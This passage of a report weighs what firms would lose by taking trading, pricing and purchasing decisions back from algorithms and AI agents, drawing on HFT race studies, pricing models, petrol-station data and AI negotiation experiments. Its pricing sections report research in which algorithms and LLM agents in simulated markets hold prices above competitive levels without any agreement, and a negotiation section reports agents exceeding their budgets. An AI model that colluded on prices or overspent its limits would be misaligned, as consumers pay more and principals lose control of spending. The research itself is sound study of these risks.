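Article 14 does not yet apply even to the insurer. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, as the law firm Garrigues reported. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services. For AI built into regulated products, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2028. The kitchen shop and the manufacturer will have to secure their own stop controls through their contracts and the way they set up the software.

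### After the system stops

A kill function cancels only orders that nobody has yet accepted. Undoing a completed trade usually takes another firm's consent or a special rule. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member can't do so for technical reasons. The same provision covers cancelling completed trades when the venue's own systems malfunction, which would not help a member whose algorithm had gone wrong. Some exchanges' rules let them cancel plainly mistaken trades, but a firm can't count on that.

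Purchases work in much the same way. If the manufacturer stops its agent after it has placed 40 orders, the agent will place no more, but the suppliers who accepted those orders can still deliver the goods and bill for them. The manufacturer would have to negotiate each cancellation separately or take the goods.

A good stop control therefore prevents further harm, which is valuable when a fault costs $10 million a minute, but it does not give the firm a way to carry on its business the next day. RTS 6 goes further than most rules because it requires plans for managing open orders and positions after a shutdown. But the plans must also, where appropriate, ensure a timely return to algorithmic trading, and the firm must employ staff who can manage the algorithms. These requirements do not oblige it to keep traders who could do the algorithms' work, so a broker could pass every test of its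 kill function and still have nobody who can sell half a million shares for a pension fund by hand.

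## Estimating the loss in trading

Even if a trading firm has a working stop control and experienced people ready to take over, it can lose money as soon as they start trading, because its competitors' computers react faster than they do. The size of the loss depends on what the firm does in the market. Market makers are among the most exposed. They offer both to buy and to sell the same share, and earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread.

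Suppose a share is worth £10.00, and a dealer offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 or sell 1,000 at £10.01. She earns a penny a share, or £10, each time an investor trades with her, so 120 trades a day bring in £1,200. Then the price of a stock index future jumps in Chicago, and the share is now worth £10.05. Her offer to sell at £10.01 is out of date. If someone accepts it before she can change it, which traders call sniping, they make 4p a share, or £40, at her expense.

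If the share's value jumps by 5p, up or down, 30 times a day and she is too slow every time, she loses £1,200. That cancels everything she earned from investors, and she still has wages to pay. With software that withdraws a third of the outdated quotes in time, she would lose only £800 and keep £400. If she charged investors 2p a share to make up for being slow, they would trade with faster dealers who still charge 1p.

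### Why every firm buys speed

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) models this problem with trading firms that have no private information and all see the same news at the same moment. One of them still profits, because an exchange processes orders one at a time, and the first order to arrive trades at the outdated quote, however small its lead.

In the model, one firm posts quotes and the others wait to snipe them. When the share's value jumps, the market maker sends a cancellation and the snipers send orders to trade. If N firms are equally fast, each has a 1/N chance of arriving first. Let Π be the total value of the outdated quotes in a day, and S what the market maker earns from investors through the spread. A sniper expects to make Π/N. The market maker keeps S but loses to a sniper in all but 1/N of the races, so it expects S − Π(N − 1)/N. Since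 any firm can choose either role, competition moves the spread until both roles earn the same, at S = Π. Investors therefore pay all of Π through the spread. In the dealer's market, S and Π are both £1,200.

To trade fast, firms must pay for microwave links, specialised chips, engineers and space beside the exchange's computers. If three firms compete in the dealer's market and a fast system costs each £200 a day, their daily profits before other costs are as follows.

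| Firms that buy speed | Profit of each fast firm | Profit of each slow firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | £400 |
| One | £1,000 | £0 |
| Two | £400 | £0 |
| All three | £200 | – |

Each firm earns more by buying speed, whatever the other two do, but all three would earn more if none of them bought it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on trading, calls the race a prisoner's dilemma for this reason. The £200 profit would not last, because it would attract more firms. With six firms, each would expect to win £200 and would spend £200 on speed, so the race would use up everything investors pay in spreads.

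In the three-firm market, a firm that went back to quoting by hand would give up £200 a day in profit and have to pay someone to do the quoting. In the six-firm market, the firm already makes no profit, so it would lose only that person's wages, but it would have nothing to pay them from. Premise 4, that the loss is larger than the firm can bear, can therefore be true of even a small loss if competition has already removed the firm's margin.

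### Races on the London Stock Exchange

The model does not show how much money is at stake in real markets. Budish and colleagues estimated that one such trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year. Measuring the races across a whole market is harder because public data record only the winners, and an order that arrives too late does not change the public list of offers.

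Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, avoided this problem by using the exchange's messages, which include the replies sent to traders who were too late. The Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain the messages from the London Stock Exchange. The roughly 2.2 billion messages covered shares in 350 of the largest companies from 17 August to 16 October 2015.

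The researchers counted a race when at least two traders tried to take or cancel quotes for the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon after the first to be a reaction to it. The maximum gap allowed between them averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never exceeded 500.

Shares in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have come close enough together to look like a race. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. Races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the day, yet accounted for 22% of trading by value.

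Winning a race was worth only about £2 on average, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races. But the researchers estimate that races in British shares were worth about £60 million a year in total. Extrapolating to the world's stock markets, they estimate about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. The global figure is less certain than the British one because it assumes that other markets resemble London's.

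The races added £53,400 to the cost of every £1 billion traded outside them. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading, as measured by the spread, by 17%. This estimate applies if the races end but computers keep trading, for example under the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues propose. If people took over from the computers, investors might well pay more, because the arrival of trading algorithms had narrowed spreads.

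The London figures allow a rough estimate of L, the lost profit, for a firm that relies on sniping for its profit. Six firms won 82% of the races. If their share of the money was similar, each made an average of about £8 million a year from British shares, before paying for speed. A person takes around 200,000 microseconds to react, so a firm that went back to trading by hand would lose almost all of this income. Its savings on equipment would offset part of the loss.

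The loss for a market maker is harder to estimate, because many slower firms also post quotes. Firms outside the top six provided 58% of the quotes that others took in races, measured by value, and they rarely tried to cancel in time. Aquilina and colleagues show that this is consistent with the model, in which a slow firm that loses every race breaks even at the spread where a fast firm earns as much from quoting as from sniping.

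They also measured how much of the spread firms kept after accounting for price moves in the ten seconds after each trade. The top six firms and the other firms both made money on their quotes outside races, but lost more than that in races. Overall, the top six lost about £8,600 per £1 billion traded against their quotes, and the others lost about £30,200. The difference of £21,600 is small, given that the other firms tried to cancel only a fifth as often as the top six.

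But this is a poor guide to the cost of quoting by hand. The slower firms probably use computers too, and some may be brokers carrying out investors' orders, who don't need to earn the spread. With a race every minute in each share, a person quoting ten shares would have to correct an outdated price every six seconds. That person would lose the races and also miss many ordinary trades while catching up.

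### Newer evidence on speed

The London data are more than ten years old, and newer studies that rely on public data cannot count races the same way. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of futures trading at the Chicago exchange CME, finds gaps between events as short as the winning margins in London but cannot identify the losers. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) finds that roughly 25% of events in its data followed the previous one too quickly to be a reaction to it. This figure is not comparable with London's 22%, because only some of these events were races and the data omit the losing orders in real races.

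The evidence on timing is clearer. *Automated Trading System*, a summary of research using data from 2019 to 2025, examines how futures prices respond to American economic news. Most of the trading profit came within the first 200 microseconds at CME and the first 30 milliseconds at the German exchange Eurex, before a person could press a key.

A dispute at Eurex suggests that a trading firm can lose a lot of revenue by being only slightly slower than its rivals. The Paris trading firm Mosaic Finance alleges that its rivals gain 3.2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) by sending fragments of orders before they know whether they want to trade. According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates*, Mosaic tried the method in ten trading sessions in April and May 2024, and the share of attempts in which it was first to trade futures on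 Germany's DAX index rose from 7% to 28%. Mosaic estimates that the practice costs it €75 million a year in revenue and alleges that it has brought the firm close to insolvency. Eurex permits firms to send orders speculatively within its limits and says it has found no irregular activity.

The €75 million figure is an extrapolation from ten sessions, and Mosaic has an interest in a high figure. Even so, the firm was fully automated and only a few billionths of a second behind. If its account is roughly right, a firm in the same business could not survive a return to manual trading while its rivals stayed automated.

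### Traders who do not need to be first

A firm that makes its money from short-lived price differences has no manual version of its business to return to. A bank could close its market-making desk and keep lending, but it would be giving up market-making rather than returning those decisions to people.

Long-term investors, by contrast, do not lose a race when they take longer to decide. Suppose the pension fund with half a million shares to sell, worth £5 million at £10 each, thinks the company will do badly over the next five years. If the trustees take another week to decide, the price may move against them or in their favour. At the average spread in the London data, the sale would cost the fund about £1,600, of which the races account for about £270. Aquilina and colleagues say that households need not worry about this cost when they save for retirement.

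Outdated prices give the fund another reason, besides the size of its order, to leave execution to its broker's software. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research on dark pools, which are trading venues that do not display their orders. High-frequency traders were on the profitable side of at least 96% of the trades made there at outdated prices. An investor who left an order there unattended could easily be on the losing side.

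The fund's staff can therefore decide which shares to sell and in which week, and leave the rest to the broker's software. This partial withdrawal costs little because the decisions the fund takes back are not urgent. The fund can change brokers if it dislikes how one trades, but it still needs a broker that has the software.

Many firms fall between the fund and the sniper, such as a hedge fund that buys shares within minutes of a company's results. The hedge fund could estimate part of its L from its own records. If a person would take 20 minutes longer than the software to reach each decision, the firm can reprice each of last year's trades at the market price 20 minutes later and compare the profits. This assumes people would have made the same choices as the software, so it measures only the cost of delay. A firm whose profit disappears after a 20-minute delay can't return those decisions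 to people, but one that loses 3% of its profit probably can.

### The New York trading floor

The New York Stock Exchange still uses human floor traders. In 2023 it was the only one of 13 registered American exchanges to do so, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). The exchange closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of Covid-19, which let researchers see how the market worked without these traders.

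Two groups worked on the floor. Floor brokers carry out orders for clients, and designated market makers have a duty to keep trading orderly in the shares assigned to them, using both computers and their own judgement. About 80% of the exchange's volume was already electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). During the closure, the market makers worked remotely, but the floor brokers could not trade.

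Share prices were swinging violently in March 2020, so spreads could have widened even if the floor had stayed open. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) separates the two effects by comparing New York's shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, which had no floor to close. If spreads had risen by 5 cents in New York and 3 cents on Nasdaq, this method would attribute the extra 2 cents to the closure.

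They found that spreads widened in New York relative to Nasdaq and that pricing errors grew. These errors are temporary departures of a share's price from its underlying value, and the University at Buffalo puts their increase at 2% to 6%. The comparison is much better than a simple before-and-after one, but it assumes that the pandemic would otherwise have affected both groups of shares equally, which is hard to be sure of in such an unusual month.

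The floor reopened in stages, which helped the researchers investigate why it mattered. Some of the brokers returned on 26 May, while the designated market makers continued to work remotely. Some of the market makers followed in June. Brogaard and colleagues compared the two partial reopenings and conclude that meeting in person helps traders pass on useful information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that clients can improve the result by giving a floor broker some discretion over how to carry out an order.

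Other studies of the closure disagree about whether the floor helped. The exchange's researchers also found wider spreads and fewer shares available to trade in the last half hour of the day. However, their employer runs the floor, and they compared the weeks of the crash with those of the rebound.

Hu and Murphy reached a less favourable conclusion about the closing auction, which sets each share's final price of the day. According to the Congressional Research Service, they found that the exchange's advance indications of closing prices became more accurate once the floor had shut. Their paper, *Vestigial Tails?*, explains that New York lets floor brokers submit orders late in the auction, while Nasdaq has no such arrangement. New York's closing prices were more likely than Nasdaq's to reverse afterwards, which suggests that late orders had pushed them away from the shares' value. An earlier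 abstract of Brogaard and colleagues' paper, reproduced by Interactive Brokers, places the floor's strongest benefits in the opening and closing auctions. The two teams used different measures and their disagreement about the closing auction is unresolved, but there is stronger evidence that the floor narrowed spreads.

If Brogaard and colleagues are right, premise 1 is not true of every decision, even in a market that computers dominate, because people contributed something that the software did not. But their result is little evidence for or against premise 3, that a firm loses profit when it returns decisions to people. Narrower spreads and more accurate prices benefit everyone who trades the share, and a broker's employer can't charge them all for that benefit. The closure also removed a few hundred people from a mostly automated market, whereas premise 3 is about a firm replacing its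 algorithms with people.

The exchange's rules also kept some of the floor brokers' work from going to computers off the floor. When the floor is open, the brokers have a monopoly on the final 10 minutes of trading on the exchange, according to the Congressional Research Service. The closing auctions account for about 6% of typical daily volume, and index funds rely on the prices these auctions set. Even with this protection, the number of floor brokers fell from about 2,000 to a few hundred in the few decades before the pandemic.

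## Estimating the loss in pricing

A shop with an out-of-date price loses only the customers who check elsewhere and switch, whereas a slow market maker loses money to faster traders who exploit its out-of-date quotes. The shop's competitors may also raise their prices. Under some conditions, a slow shop earns as much as it did before anyone had pricing software, or slightly more.

### Two firms at different speeds

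Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model two firms that sell similar but not identical products, one of which can change its price more often than the other. In the model, the slow firm knows that the fast firm would soon follow any price cut, so cutting would win it few customers. Both firms therefore charge more than they would if they were equally slow, but the fast firm charges a little less than the slow firm and takes some of its customers. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose software always undercuts a rival by $3. The rival has little reason to lower its price because it can never become the cheaper of the two.

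Suppose two firms each sell q = 1 − p + 0.5r units, where p is the firm's own price and r is its rival's, and neither has any costs. If r stays fixed, a firm earns the most by charging p = 0.5 + 0.25r. When both firms set prices slowly and at the same time, both prices settle at 2/3. Each firm then sells 2/3 of a unit and earns 0.444.

Suppose the second firm buys software that always responds to the first firm's price with its own most profitable price. The first firm can work out that if it charges p, its rival will charge 0.5 + 0.25p, so it expects to sell 1.25 − 0.875p. Its most profitable price is 0.714, at which it earns 0.446. The second firm then charges 0.679 and earns 0.460.

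If both firms have fast software, their profits depend on how it sets prices. Programs that only reprice often, each taking the other's current price as given, bring prices back to 2/3. But a program can also commit its owner to a rule, such as moving its price by 78% of any change in the other's. If both programs follow this rule, a firm that cuts its price wins few customers, so both prices can stay at 0.9, where each firm earns 0.495. As the rules approach exact matching, both prices approach 1, the price a cartel would choose, and each firm's profit approaches 0.5. Brown and MacKay show that simple rules of this kind can raise prices as high as the cartel level without any agreement between the firms.

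| Software | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has it | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Only the second firm has it | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Both have it and reprice often | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Both have it and hold the cartel price | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If the first firm gave up its software while both were holding the cartel price, its profit would fall about 11%, from 0.5 to 0.446. It would still earn slightly more than if neither firm had software. If both firms were repricing often but not holding the cartel price, the first firm would gain by giving up its software. In Brown and MacKay's own example, where customers switch more readily, a firm in that position would pay up to 8% of its profit to become slower. These figures leave out the wages of the people who would set the prices. A real firm would have to add those wages to L, its lost profit.

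Large retailers change prices at very different speeds. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the five could change prices within the hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday morning. The weekly retailers charged around 30% more than the fastest one for the same products. The two fastest retailers changed their prices more often in the three days after a weekly retailer changed a price.

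The weekly retailers were still among the five largest online sellers of these medicines, so slow pricing had not driven them out of the market. But the data do not include profits, and four of the five retailers also had many physical stores. The weekly retailers' regular Sunday updates suggest that they used software too. In laboratory experiments by Deck and Wilson, which Brown and MacKay cite, people who used automated price matching earned more than people who set prices by hand.

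### What could make the loss larger

The 11% loss depends on how readily customers switch between the two products. If the 0.5 in the demand formula were 0.9, the products would be much closer substitutes. Two firms holding the cartel price would then earn 2.5 each, and one that gave up its software would earn 0.88, a loss of 65%. That is still slightly more than the 0.83 each firm would have earned before either had software.

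The fast firm might also threaten the slow firm, rather than only respond with its own most profitable price. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) studies a fast firm that commits for a long time to charging a lower price whenever the slow firm departs from a target the fast firm has chosen. In the paper's main example, the slow firm earns 0.76, compared with 0.75 if neither firm had software and 1.00 if the two colluded. The fast firm earns 1.21, so it takes nearly all the gain from higher prices.

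In that example, the fast firm threatens only to respond with its most profitable price. Brown and MacKay also consider a threat to sell at cost, which lets the fast firm take more. In the two-firm market above, the slow firm could earn at most 0.25 if its rival charged nothing, so a rival committed to that threat could hold the slow firm's profit close to that level. That is half what the slow firm earned at the cartel price and well below the 0.444 it earned before either firm had software. The fast firm would earn nothing while it carried out the threat, so the slow firm might reasonably doubt that it would do so.

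The slow firm can end up charging a high price without understanding the rule. Brown and MacKay also model a slow firm that knows nothing about its rival's software and moves its price in whichever direction has been raising its profit. If the fast firm's price follows the slow firm's up and down, these experiments lead the slow firm to a price above the competitive level.

These models also leave out what firms earn by using software to forecast demand. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, points out that a firm can profit from such software even if its rivals have none, because it can charge more when demand is strong and less when it is weak. Suppose half of a hotel's nights are busy and half are quiet, and the 1 in the demand formula becomes 1.3 on busy nights and 0.7 on quiet ones. If every hotel in a large city has software that adjusts its prices to demand,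 each earns an average of 0.484. A hotel that went back to one price for every night would earn 0.444, or 8% less.

In Harrington's model, a hotel that sets a single price charges the same amount, and so earns the same average profit, however many of its rivals use pricing software. A hotel that stopped using the software would therefore lose 8% of its average profit whether it stopped alone or all the hotels stopped together, and a rule that made them all stop would not reduce the loss. This is a mild case of dependence on the technology, since a manager who knew the dates of the local trade fairs could recover part of the loss by adjusting prices by hand.

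### When the software is wrong

Pricing software can also keep prices high by mistake. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies programs that estimate demand from past sales without accounting for competitors' prices. If two firms' prices happen to rise together, each firm loses fewer customers than it would have lost by raising its price alone. Each program then underestimates how much customers care about price and sets its price too high. The paper finds that this happens even when the firms don't communicate or punish each other.

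A firm that returned pricing to a well-informed manager could earn more against such a program, at least for a while. If the rival's program kept its price at 1 in the two-firm market, a manager who charged 0.75 would earn 0.563, compared with the 0.5 the firm earned with its own software. The advantage would shrink once the rival's program responded to its lost sales.

AI agents can keep prices high as well. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) finds that agents in simulated markets charged more than the competitive price even when one firm's product was better than the other's. The simulations do not include a firm that stops using its agent. That firm's loss would depend on whether the other firm's agent kept its price high afterwards.

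### German petrol stations

German petrol stations offer better evidence because they have to publish their prices, and pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. According to the software's developers, most stations that adopt it let it run without human intervention, which makes this a real case of delegation. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between the retail price and the cost of the fuel.

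No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, an article by two of the researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023), describes the method. The team looked at four signs: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each sign, they found the week with the sharpest break in the station's behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

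Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy software just when its local market was becoming more profitable. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. This share could affect a station's decision because the brand's head office may help pay for the software. The method would fail if brands that promoted the software changed something else at the same time, such as their loyalty schemes.

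Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. Where all had adopted, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits the explanation that the software made price cuts pointless, though the researchers never saw the programs.

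Suppose two stations use pricing software, and each earns a margin of 14 cents a litre on 3 million litres a year, or €420,000. One of them returns its pricing to the manager. If the finding also held in reverse, its margin would fall to about 10 cents, or €300,000 a year. With other costs of €250,000, its profit would drop from €170,000 to €50,000, roughly what it was before the software arrived. Its rival would lose the higher margin too. If the landlord had meanwhile raised the rent by €60,000 because business was good, the station would now lose €10,000 a year.

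The finding may not hold for stations that give up pricing software, because Assad and colleagues studied only stations adopting it. A station that stopped using it might keep some of the high margin if its rival's prices stayed high, or it might lose customers to a rival that could now undercut it within minutes. Germany's 2026 rule allowing price rises only at noon does not show what happens when one station stops, because it slows every station at once.

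### Coles leaves the price-sharing platform

The closest measured case of a firm becoming slower on its own comes from Australia. The country's five largest petrol retailers subscribed to a service called Informed Sources, which showed each of them the others' prices, station by station, every 15 or 30 minutes. The competition regulator alleged in 2014 that this helped them coordinate. To settle the case, Coles left the service in April 2016, while the other four retailers stayed. Informed Sources then sent people to record the prices at most Coles stations in Melbourne every day, so the other four could still watch Coles much more closely than Coles could watch them.

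Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition weakened. Coles began holding its prices for several days at a time while its rivals changed theirs daily. In the full working paper, Byrne and colleagues estimate that Coles' margin rose by 5.9 Australian cents a litre and its rivals' by 3.4 cents. Coles lost a third of its market share, but its daily profit rose by 4%. Its rivals' profits rose by 38% to 77%.

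This is close to what Brown and MacKay's model predicts for one slow firm among faster ones. It may also explain why none of the five had left earlier. A firm that leaves gains a little, but each would rather stay and have a rival leave. A manager whose bonus depends on market share would have considered the result very bad.

Coles lost its data, not its software, so the case doesn't show how well people would have set the prices. The profit figures come from a model of where drivers buy petrol, not from Coles' accounts. Coles also agreed to stay off such services for five years, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026). Its rivals could therefore count on it continuing to react slowly. They might respond differently to a firm that could switch its software back on the next day.

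The five retailers had probably not been competing hard before Coles left. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports Byrne's finding, based on seven years of Melbourne data, that retailers had used the platform to coordinate and had raised margins by about 30%. A follow-up paper, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2024), argues that removing only one firm from such a platform may fail to disrupt coordination. Coles may therefore have lost little by leaving partly because its rivals kept their prices high. A firm whose rivals had been undercutting each other could not count on them to do the same.

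Landlords who use rent-setting software may be in a similar position. Harrington cites a study by Calder-Wang and Kim, which found that wider use of the software can raise rents even in buildings that don't use it. A landlord who stopped using it while others continued might therefore keep part of the higher rent.

### Sellers on online marketplaces

Firms that are slow to change their prices lose far more on an online marketplace, where several sellers often offer the same product on one page. The platform picks one seller's offer as the default, which goes into the basket when a shopper clicks to buy. That choice depends heavily on price, and the other sellers get only the shoppers who look beyond the default.

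Suppose two sellers offer the same kettle, which costs each of them €24. Each day 100 shoppers buy one, and 90 of them take the default offer. While both sellers use software to set prices, each sells 50 kettles a day at about €29, for a daily profit of about €250. Then one seller goes back to setting its price once each morning. Its rival's software undercuts it by 10 cents within 90 seconds and holds the default offer until the next day. The first seller can now sell only to the 10 shoppers who look further, so its daily profit is at most about €50.

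The slow seller could try to undercut the lowest price its rival's software is set to charge. If that is €25, it could charge €24.90 and win all 100 sales, but it would make only €90. Either way, it would lose well over half its profit on the kettle, and paying someone to set the prices might use up the rest. The slow firm in Brown and MacKay's model does better because many of its customers prefer its product even at a somewhat higher price.

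The 90-second figure is realistic. Brown and MacKay report that one supplier of repricing software sells a basic version that updates prices every hour and a premium version that reacts to competitors within 90 seconds. A seller that chooses the cheaper version may therefore lose the default offer even though it still uses software to set prices.

In 2016 the computer scientists Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson identified more than 500 Amazon sellers that appeared to use pricing algorithms. These sellers won the default offer more often than others, even when they did not have the lowest price. They also had more customer feedback, so some of their success may have come from their size and reputation rather than their software.

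Later studies show that marketplace software doesn't always push prices down. Brown and MacKay cite work by Musolff on Amazon sellers whose programs undercut a rival step by step and then reset to a higher price, which the rival can undercut in turn. In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Hanspach, Sapi and Wieting (2024) found that sellers with pricing algorithms on Bol.com, a large Dutch and Belgian marketplace, could either raise or lower the price of the default offer. A seller that took pricing back from its software might therefore gain when its rivals' programs reset to a high price, but only if it noticed the reset and changed its own price before they began undercutting again.

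None of these studies followed sellers that switched their software off, so the loss on a marketplace is still an estimate. A seller can estimate its own loss from its records by counting the sales it made through the default offer in the hours after a competitor changed a price. If few of its products have competing sellers, it could price nearly all its products by hand. If the kitchenware shop also sold on a marketplace, it could set the prices on its own website by hand and leave the software to price the kettles that other sellers also offer.

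## Estimating the loss in purchasing and negotiation

Except in a shortage, a firm seldom has to buy supplies faster than its rivals, so a human buyer who takes a day longer than an AI agent to order bearings will usually still get them. Taking purchasing back may still cost the firm money, because an agent can negotiate with hundreds of small suppliers that human buyers have no time for, and it may get better terms in each negotiation. The firm stops making new savings on small contracts as soon as it switches the agent off, although contracts already signed keep their terms until they expire. Whether it also gets worse terms on large contracts depends on how well its buyers negotiate and on the person or AI agent bargaining for the supplier.

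Suppose the manufacturer with the purchasing agent makes a profit of €800,000 a year. It spends €9 million a year with 40 large suppliers and €1 million with 500 small ones. If it goes back to two human buyers, they will bargain with the 40 and pay whatever the 500 ask. If the agent was saving 3% on the small contracts, the manufacturer loses €30,000 a year on them. If the buyers also pay the large suppliers 1% more than the agent would have, that costs another €90,000. The buyers' wages are €120,000 a year and the agent cost €40,000 a year to run, which adds €80,000. The lost profit, L, is therefore €200,000 a year, a quarter of the total. The buyers would have to pay the large suppliers nearly 8% more than the agent before the manufacturer made a loss.

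### Small contracts at Walmart

The 3% in this example is the saving that Walmart reports. Since 2021, Walmart has used software from a company called Pactum to negotiate with some of its suppliers. *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) describes how the software works. Pactum's staff first ask the customer what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality, which of these it would trade for others, and which limits it will not cross. A chatbot then asks each supplier about its preferences and looks for the combination of terms that is worth most to the customer and still acceptable to the supplier.

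Walmart used the chatbot for smaller contracts for equipment such as shopping carts, not for the goods on its shelves. Walmart closed deals in days rather than weeks, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, says Walmart reached deals with 68% of suppliers and saved an average of 3% on these contracts. Pactum also gives the 3% figure and says its software negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once. In 2021 its co-founder told Kahn that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% on each deal.

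All these figures come from the vendor or its customer, and both have reasons to publicise a success. The saving may include discounts that suppliers would have given to anyone who asked. It also covers only the contracts where the two sides agreed. If the other 32% of suppliers had contracts of similar size and conceded nothing, the average saving across all the suppliers was about 2%.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation, offers some independent support. It had 18 AI models run an online business for a simulated year, including haggling with suppliers. Accepting every supplier's first quote would have scored 0.50 on its measure of bargaining. The models scored between 0.596 and 0.811, although none pushed prices down to the suppliers' costs. First quotes are a reasonable comparison for small contracts, because a firm without an agent often accepts them. But the suppliers were simulated,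 so the scores cannot be converted into a percentage saving for a real firm.

The software's fee can cancel the saving. In 2021 Pactum charged $120,000 a year for a licence, plus a fee for each successful deal or a share of the first year's gains. At a saving of 3%, a customer needed $4 million of small contracts to cover the licence alone. The manufacturer had €1 million of them and would have made more money without the software. A large company with $200 million of small contracts would save $6 million a year before fees. Yet if those contracts made up 5% of its costs, giving up the saving would raise its total costs by only 0.15%, so its rivals could undercut it only slightly.

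Firms keep different amounts of control over these negotiations. Walmart also lets AI negotiate restocking terms for some frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, while a person approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk, according to MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. Pactum's sales page *Capture savings* promises that customers set the limits before launch, that anything outside those limits goes to the customer's staff, and that the system records every offer and decision. These records would help a firm that took negotiation back from the AI, because its buyers could look up what each supplier had accepted.

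A person may also handle some suppliers better. A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management on AI negotiation at Walmart and Maersk describes difficulty maintaining relationships with suppliers, although three out of four suppliers told Walmart that they preferred the chatbot. Such difficulty matters more with a supplier of custom parts than with one that sells shopping carts.

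### Strong agents against weak ones

A firm can negotiate its large contracts without software, so the loss to estimate is how much worse its terms would be. Most experiments address this indirectly, by having strong AI agents negotiate against weak ones. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 products, drawn from electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price, and the two sides had up to 30 rounds to agree.

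To estimate the loss from using a weaker model, the researchers took the 39 cases in which every pairing they compared had reached a deal. Their baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bargaining against itself. When a weaker model replaced it as buyer, the average price rose by 1% to 2%. When a weaker model replaced it as seller, the price fell by 7% to 14%, and the seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage because its costs stay the same. The average price was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect house sales. The models are also old now.

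In the experiment, AI agents made mistakes that a firm would avoid by taking these decisions back. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, and even the strongest models did so occasionally. Agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend, so a firm that gives its agent a generous limit may overpay without any error showing up in its records.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar test with real belongings in *Project Deal* (2026). It gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each, and they told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded for them without asking for approval. The company ran the market four times in parallel, and the employees carried out the deals from one run, which produced 186 trades worth just over $4,000. That run and one other used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.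 In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer. Employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent apparently did not notice their disadvantage. A firm might also fail to notice that its human buyers get slightly worse terms than an agent would, unless it compares the two.

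| What the agents traded | Average price | A weaker buyer pays | A weaker seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics, vehicles and property | $1.4 million | 1–2% more | 7–14% less |
| Employees' belongings | $20 | about 12% more | about 13% less |

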